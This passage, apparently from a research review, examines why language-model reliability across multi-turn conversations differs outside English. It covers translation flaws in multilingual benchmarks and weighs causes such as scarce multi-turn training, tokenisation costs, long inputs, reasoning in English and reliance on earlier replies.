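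The split may not hold for other agents. Qwen 3.6 35B has a gap of 18.4 points on the same translations, twice Claude's. Since both agents face the same faulty tasks, the model itself probably accounts for a larger share of Qwen's gap than of Claude's.

### The translated MultiChallenge conversations

LILT's analysis is the only one of these breakdowns that uses conversations. The company translated MultiChallenge into Arabic, German and Korean and tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Bilingual experts corrected the translations and marked failures caused by features of the language, such as pronouns that speakers leave out. LILT attributes 10.6 to 25.6% of the gap to faulty data, about 2% to these language features and 72.1 to 87.3% to the models.

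The last figure is what the experts could not explain otherwise, so any error they missed counts against the models. The post doesn't give the number of conversations they changed. LILT also sells multilingual training data and recommends more of it as the remedy. The result may still be right, but an independent team should repeat the analysis.

In conversations of 6 to 10 turns, GPT-5.2 passed 54.8% in English and 40.9% in both Arabic and Korean. LILT reports that English scores stayed stable as conversations got longer, while scores in the other languages fell. The percentages are consistent with 51 and 38 successes out of 93, a difference of about 13 conversations. Longer conversations also give a translator more chances to be inconsistent, and LILT doesn't say whether these scores come from before or after the corrections.

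Some of the differences are tiny. On self-coherence, Arabic scores 52% and English 50%, a gap of probably one conversation out of 50. The large drops in Arabic and Korean are in versioned editing, the category where mismatched names for revisions hurt scores the most.

### When a test makes the gap look too small

Tests can also hide real gaps, most obviously by leaving out the languages models handle worst. In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) translated four existing tests into up to 198 languages. They compared the low-resource languages each test already covered with a much larger set.

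An older model, BLOOMz, averaged 63.0% in the low-resource languages of XCOPA, a test of everyday reasoning, but 54.3% in the larger set of languages, so the usual selection made it look 8.7 points better. On another test, XStoryCloze, the difference was 14.9 points. Aya, a model trained on more languages, showed differences of three points or less. Some of these differences may also come from translation errors, because machine translation is worse in rarer languages.

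Each question in XCOPA and XStoryCloze has two possible answers, so BLOOMz's 54.3% is barely better than guessing. *MultiLoKo* (2025) points out that a small gap between languages can mean that a model does equally badly in all of them.

OmnilingualGAIA2's ten languages, which include Spanish and Hindi, are all widely spoken, so its results may not apply to Yoruba or Lao. MAPS translates the user's request but leaves websites and documents in English. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that its scores are therefore an upper limit on how well agents would do in a fully localised setting.

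Translation can also make individual tasks easier. A model that was supposed to translate one GAIA question into German wrote Italian instead and included the answer, "Honolulu, Quincy", in the text. Clean synthetic speech can also raise scores. In English, models passed about two percentage points more conversations with it than with human recordings.

### What a careful test would check

Mistranslations are common among tasks that strong models always solve in English and never solve in the other language, so those are good tasks to check first. Bilingual readers should also check a random sample of the tasks that models solve, because a leaked answer won't show up as a failure. For doubtful tasks, a person can translate the text back into English. If the model still fails on the back-translated text, the original translation has probably lost something. The English version needs checking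 too, since Peter and colleagues revised 22 of MGSM's 250 English questions.

People who speak each language should then grade some of the replies that the models actually wrote, from both the single-turn and the multi-turn version. Caciolai and colleagues tested their judge on translated copies of English runs and found high agreement with people in every language, but a judge may find an agent's own Turkish harder to grade than a translation. If the judge rejects a share *r* of good replies and passes a share *a* of bad ones, readers can estimate the true pass rate from the measured one:

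true pass rate = (measured pass rate − *a*) / (1 − *r* − *a*)

If a judge wrongly passes 15% of bad replies and wrongly fails 15% of good ones, a measured pass rate of 57% means the true rate is (0.57 − 0.15) / 0.70, or 60%. Researchers should measure both error rates separately for each language, and for single-turn and multi-turn replies, because replies that depend on earlier messages may be harder to grade.

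If the test uses a simulated user, someone should also read a sample of conversations in each language and count how often the simulated user omits or changes a fact. Any correction to a task should go into both its single-turn and multi-turn versions, because correcting only one could create a conversational loss.

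## Why would reliability change outside English text?

The four main possible explanations are too little training on multi-turn conversations, longer inputs, reasoning in English about a conversation in another language, and reliance on the model's own earlier replies. Experiments in English text show that training can shrink the conversational loss and that the model's earlier replies contribute to it. No published experiment appears to have tested whether any of the four affects the conversational loss in another language, so their role there is conjecture.

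The possible causes would affect scores differently. A cause that makes every reply worse lowers single-turn and multi-turn scores together, so both are lower than for English text, but the drop from single-turn to multi-turn is only slightly larger. If a cause acts only between turns, that drop grows while single-turn scores stay the same.

| Candidate cause | Predicted single-turn score outside English text | Predicted conversational loss | Evidence so far |
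|---|---|---|---|
| Too little multi-turn training | About the same | Larger where such training is scarcer | Interventions in English text |
| Longer inputs | Lower | Slightly larger, as replies pile up | Interventions on length; the link to language is a correlation |
| Reasoning in English | Lower where the model mistranslates | About the same, unless short messages are harder to translate | Interventions on single questions |
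| Reliance on earlier replies | The same | Larger if the model corrects its mistakes less often | Interventions in English text and on video |

### Too little training on conversations

Developers train chat models partly on example conversations, and in open training recipes most of these have only one user message. A model trained this way gets little practice at waiting for missing facts or revising an answer. If multi-turn examples are even rarer in Thai or Swahili than in English, reliability should drop more over a conversation in those languages.

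*TurnWise* tested whether training on more multi-turn conversations helps Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers started with one-message prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote paraphrases or related questions, which became the earlier user messages in a conversation that ended with the original prompt. GPT-4.1 and other models wrote the replies.

The test compares a model's last reply in a conversation with its reply to the same request on its own. GPT-4.1 picks the better one, so a win rate of 50% means that the conversation doesn't make replies worse. Olmo's conversational replies won 30.1% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Training on another 10,000 multi-turn conversations raised this to 42.9%, but scores on single-turn tests of instruction following and general knowledge fell by about five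 points each. In preference tuning, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, 20,000 extra conversations raised the win rate from 35.0% to 44.2% and left both single-turn scores almost unchanged.

Every request in this test makes sense on its own, so the model never has to wait for a missing fact. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *FOUND IN CONVERSATION*, trained five small models for that harder situation, using sharded maths problems. The training has two stages:

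1. The model learns to imitate conversations in which the assistant postpones its answer or asks for a missing fact until the last turn. The final answer is one that the model itself wrote when it had all the shards in a single message.
2. The model goes through sharded conversations and writes its own replies. At the last turn, the training adjusts it so that the probabilities it gives to each possible next token move closer to those of the original model with all the shards in one message.

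The original model is thus the teacher in the second stage. If *p* is the teacher's probability distribution for the next token, *q* is the student's and *m* is their average, the training minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*)

KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and the whole expression is zero when teacher and student agree. The table gives percentage accuracy on the maths problems.

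| Model | CONCAT, before training | SHARDED, before | SHARDED, after | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 76% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75% |

Training lowered the smallest model's CONCAT score by 7.6 points and the others' by at most 4.4. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first stage alone raised SHARDED accuracy only to 55.6%. Accuracy reached 60.0% when the second stage used prewritten replies, compared with 71.7% when it used the model's own. Training the model to continue from its own replies evidently made a large difference.

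The models also improved on other tasks with little further training. With 96 to 201 extra examples, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 31.4% to 62.0% on sharded Database tasks, and with 45 to 67 extra examples it rose from 45.0% to 84.9% on Actions. Part of the improvement on Actions may come from learning the strict output format, because two other models finished above their original single-turn scores.

These experiments show that training can remove much of the loss, but they don't show that a lack of such training caused it. Both appear to have tested only English text. The easy transfer between tasks also counts against the prediction that the loss is larger outside English text. If the habit of waiting for missing facts carries over from maths to databases, it may also carry over from English to Thai.

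The direct evidence on other languages is only correlational. In the dialogue games in 30 languages, open-weight models scored higher in languages with more web text, but those are overall scores. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) examines the pattern of internal activity associated with a model behaving as an assistant. A language's share of web text predicted both the strength of this pattern and its similarity to the English one, even after the researchers controlled for how many tokens each language needs. Assistant training may therefore carry over less fully to languages with less web text, though a difference in internal activity need not make a model less reliable over several turns.

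### More tokens for the same sentence

A tokeniser splits a language model's input text into tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary of strings that are frequent in the training text. A common English word is usually a single token, while a word in a rarer script may break into letters or parts of letters.

In a 2023 example from Tom's Hardware's *AI Fees Up to 15x Cheaper for English Than Other Languages*, a sentence that took 17 tokens in English cost about 11 times as much in Burmese. The services charged by the token, so the Burmese version must have taken roughly 190 tokens.

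Tokenisers have improved since then for some languages. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-2, from 2019, needed 7.5 tokens for an average Hindi word, whereas in Gemma 3 one token covers almost three characters of Thai. Other languages still need many more tokens than English. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) measured 1.22 tokens per word in English with GPT-5's tokeniser, 1.87 in Swahili and 8.97 in Amharic. At these rates, a context window (the most text a model can take in at once) of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 English words but only about 14,000 Amharic ones.

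Somide concludes that the same content takes 7.4 times as many tokens in Amharic as in English. This is probably too high, because one Amharic word often expresses what takes several words in English, so a translation has fewer words. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) avoids this problem by counting the tokens in pairs of translated sentences. The ratio also depends heavily on the tokeniser, and Somide's figure falls to 2.5 with Gemma 4.

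Most test conversations are too short to fill a context window in any language. The sharded maths conversations in Chen and colleagues' study averaged between 975 and 1,905 tokens before training. Even 7.4 times as many tokens would be at most about 14,000, so the whole conversation would still fit.

Extra tokens could lower accuracy even when the text fits in the context window. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) cites an earlier finding that, across 16 African languages, more tokens per word predicted lower accuracy. But languages with little web text tend to have both inefficient tokenisation and less training data, so this correlation can't show which one lowers the scores.

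Claude's results in German are a clear counterexample. Hakimov and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 needs 92% more tokens for German than the median model does, the largest excess in any official EU language, yet German is Claude's best language in their games.

### Long inputs in different languages

Accuracy falls as inputs get longer, and in some tests it falls faster in languages with less training data. In *One ruler to measure them all*, Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025) hid sentences containing a "magic number" in books in 26 languages and asked models to find the number. In the simplest version of the test, the accuracy gap between the five languages with the largest Wikipedias and the five with the smallest grew from 11 points at 8,000 tokens to 34 at 128,000.

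Extra tokens alone can't explain this gap, because the researchers used texts with the same number of tokens in every language, so a language that needs more tokens per word got a shorter text. The researchers suggest that developers may use too little text in smaller languages when training models on long inputs, but did not test this.

The ranking of languages doesn't follow tokens per word either. At the two longest lengths, Polish came first with 88% and English sixth with 83.9%, although Polish takes more tokens per word. Chinese was fourth from the bottom with 62.1%. Each language had a different book, which may have affected the ranking. The models, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, are now old.

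A sharded conversation requires a model to combine facts, which is harder than finding a number. Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues (2026) built MLRBench to test both skills in seven languages (*Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?*). The benchmark's texts mix simple statements, such as who went to the kitchen or who took the football to the garden, with irrelevant ones. Most of the results come from one older model, Llama 3.1 8B.

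Hengle and colleagues mainly found that models effectively use less than 30% of their claimed context. They define the effective length as the longest input at which accuracy stays within 30% of the best score without irrelevant text. For Llama, this was 32,000 of 128,000 tokens with a retrieval system that first selected relevant sentences, and 16,000 without one. Both figures are averages across all seven languages, including English, so they don't measure differences between languages.

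The results for individual languages are more useful here. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy on questions whose answer is in a single sentence, when it reasoned step by step without retrieval.

| Language | 16,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Drop in points | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76 | 42 | 34 | 45% |
| German | 53 | 25 | 28 | 53% |
| Spanish | 69 | 32 | 37 | 54% |
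| Hindi | 56 | 25 | 31 | 55% |
| Chinese | 51 | 22 | 29 | 57% |
| Vietnamese | 66 | 22 | 44 | 67% |
| Arabic | 58 | 14 | 44 | 76% |

English keeps the largest share of its score, but German, Hindi and Chinese lose fewer points because they start lower. Only Spanish, Vietnamese and Arabic lose more than English both in points and as a share of their scores.

Both studies deliberately varied input length, so they show that length itself lowers accuracy. They don't show why it lowers accuracy more in some languages, and their longest inputs are far longer than most conversations. Length is also a weak explanation for the conversational loss, because the single-message version contains the same task and the conversation adds only the model's replies and a little extra wording. Where replies take several times as many tokens, as in Amharic, the added length could cause a small extra loss, mainly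 in long conversations.

### Longer inputs from sound and video

Speech and video use more tokens than text. At 25 tokens per second, the two minutes of user speech in an average *Audio MultiChallenge* conversation take about 3,000 tokens. If a model uses 250 tokens per image, the 24 frames in the sharded video test take 6,000. Real rates vary between models, but at these rates neither test comes close to filling a 128,000-token context window.

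The video frames are also present when the model gets the whole question at once, so their length can't explain the drop when the question is split across several messages. In speech, replacing the audio with the model's own transcripts helped Muse-Spark a great deal but didn't help Qwen3.8. This difference could reflect how well each model learned to use audio, or how many tokens each uses per second of audio.

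### Reasoning in English about another language

Models that reason before answering often reason in English, even when the user writes in another language. To find out whether this helps, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) made open-weight models reason either in English or in the language of the question in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*. They set the language with a system prompt and started the reasoning with a phrase such as "Ok, let me think step by step" in that language. The questions were MGSM's school maths problems and 198 difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond, which they translated into Danish and five Indian languages.

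Reasoning in English was usually more accurate. Its advantage was larger in languages with less training data, and larger on the science questions than on the maths. But it also introduced translation errors. In one Hindi problem, Mike has three pen pals and writes each of them two five-page letters a week, at six minutes a page. The correct answer is three hours:

3 × 2 × 5 × 6 = 180 minutes

QwQ-32B got this right when it reasoned in Hindi. When it reasoned in English, it took the problem to mean two letters in total and answered two hours. Two letters would take only one hour, so the mistranslation can't be its only mistake.

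GPT-4o-mini then judged how many of QwQ-32B's wrong answers involved a mistranslation. On the maths problems, the share was 77% in languages with little training data and 30% in languages with plenty. On the science questions it ranged from 33% to 44%. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 77% of a sample. The judge checked only whether the model had mistranslated or left out information, so some of these answers might have been wrong in the original language too.

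The language of the prompt also affects accuracy. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, left maths problems in their original language but switched the worked examples and the cue for the answer to English. Accuracy rose by 1 to 7 points, averaged over nine languages, while the share of replies in the problem's language fell by 22 to 80 points.

This trade-off is avoidable for at least one model. When Punglia and colleagues kept the English examples but told GLM-Z1 to answer in the language of the problem, its accuracy was 74.6%, up from 70.8% with the original prompt, and 97% of its replies were in that language.

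All of these experiments used single questions. They show that the language of reasoning can change the score, but a model has to translate a task whether it arrives in one message or in five. Translation should therefore lower the score in both cases, and lower it more over five messages only if translating is harder when the task arrives in pieces.

Reliability may change in languages such as Korean and Japanese because speakers often leave out the subject. If a Korean user says that Mike has three pen pals and later adds only "send two letters a week", a model that reasons in English has to decide whether Mike or the pen pals send the letters. A wrong choice may affect every later turn. No study seems to have measured how often this happens. In its analysis of translated MultiChallenge conversations, LILT attributed only about 2% of the gap to features such as omitted pronouns, which suggests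 that the effect is small.

### Reliance on earlier replies

In the sharded conversations, a model may guess before it has all the facts and then build on the guess. To measure the effect of the model's earlier replies, Li and colleagues took finished text conversations and replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages unchanged and had the same model write the last reply again.

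Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7. The five models had lost an average of 18.6 points from FULL to SHARDED, so removing the content of their replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

Removing the models' earlier replies changed the average score only slightly, but it had large effects in both directions. Scores rose by 22.3 points on Actions. They fell by 13.3 points on Code, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful parts of the program. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 14.9 points lower without its earlier replies, while the other four models improved on average. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures.

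The edit also shortens the conversation, so as a control Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each reply had as many words as the original. On the 264 conversations in this comparison, the short replies raised scores by 6.9 points and the padded ones by 6.8. The improvement therefore came from removing the content of the replies, which is further evidence that length is not the main problem in ordinary text conversations.

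They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had scored well in FULL and worse in SHARDED. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. This figure is high partly because each conversation had about six replies to replace, and a new attempt can succeed by chance. Of the individual replacements, about 32% improved the result, 58% made no difference and 11% made it worse.

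In 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply and continuing from there scored 8.5 points higher than continuing from the same place without the edit (95% interval 2.7 to 15.4). Both versions gave the model another try, so the difference isn't just the benefit of trying again. Some replies therefore make the outcome worse, and they aren't necessarily the latest ones, since a reply's distance from the end had almost no relation to its effect.

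Earlier replies seem to matter more in the sharded video test, where removing them closed about three-quarters of the gap to FULL for several models. The two results don't conflict, because the tasks and models differ and the video test always grades a single final answer to an unfinished question.

Whether this cause predicts a larger loss in another language depends on how often earlier replies mislead the model and how much harm they do. If half of English conversations contain a misleading reply, and such a reply lowers the chance of a correct final answer by 30 points, misleading replies add 15 points to the loss. If the share is 70% in language X and the effect of a misleading reply is the same, they add 21 points, six more than in English.

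But a model that guesses before it has all the facts will usually be wrong in any language, so misleading replies may be about as common in X as in English. Any extra loss in X would then have to come from the model being worse at noticing that a new message contradicts its guess. There is some reason to expect this, because in the video test the small Qwen3-VL 4B was much more likely than GPT-5.4 to repeat an answer that a new clue had just ruled out. If a model behaves like a smaller one when it works in a language it handles less well, it might also hold on to its mistakes for longer.

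The only direct comparison between languages comes from speech. M3-DuplexBench gave weak evidence that models' own earlier replies lowered their scores by a larger proportion in Japanese than in English.
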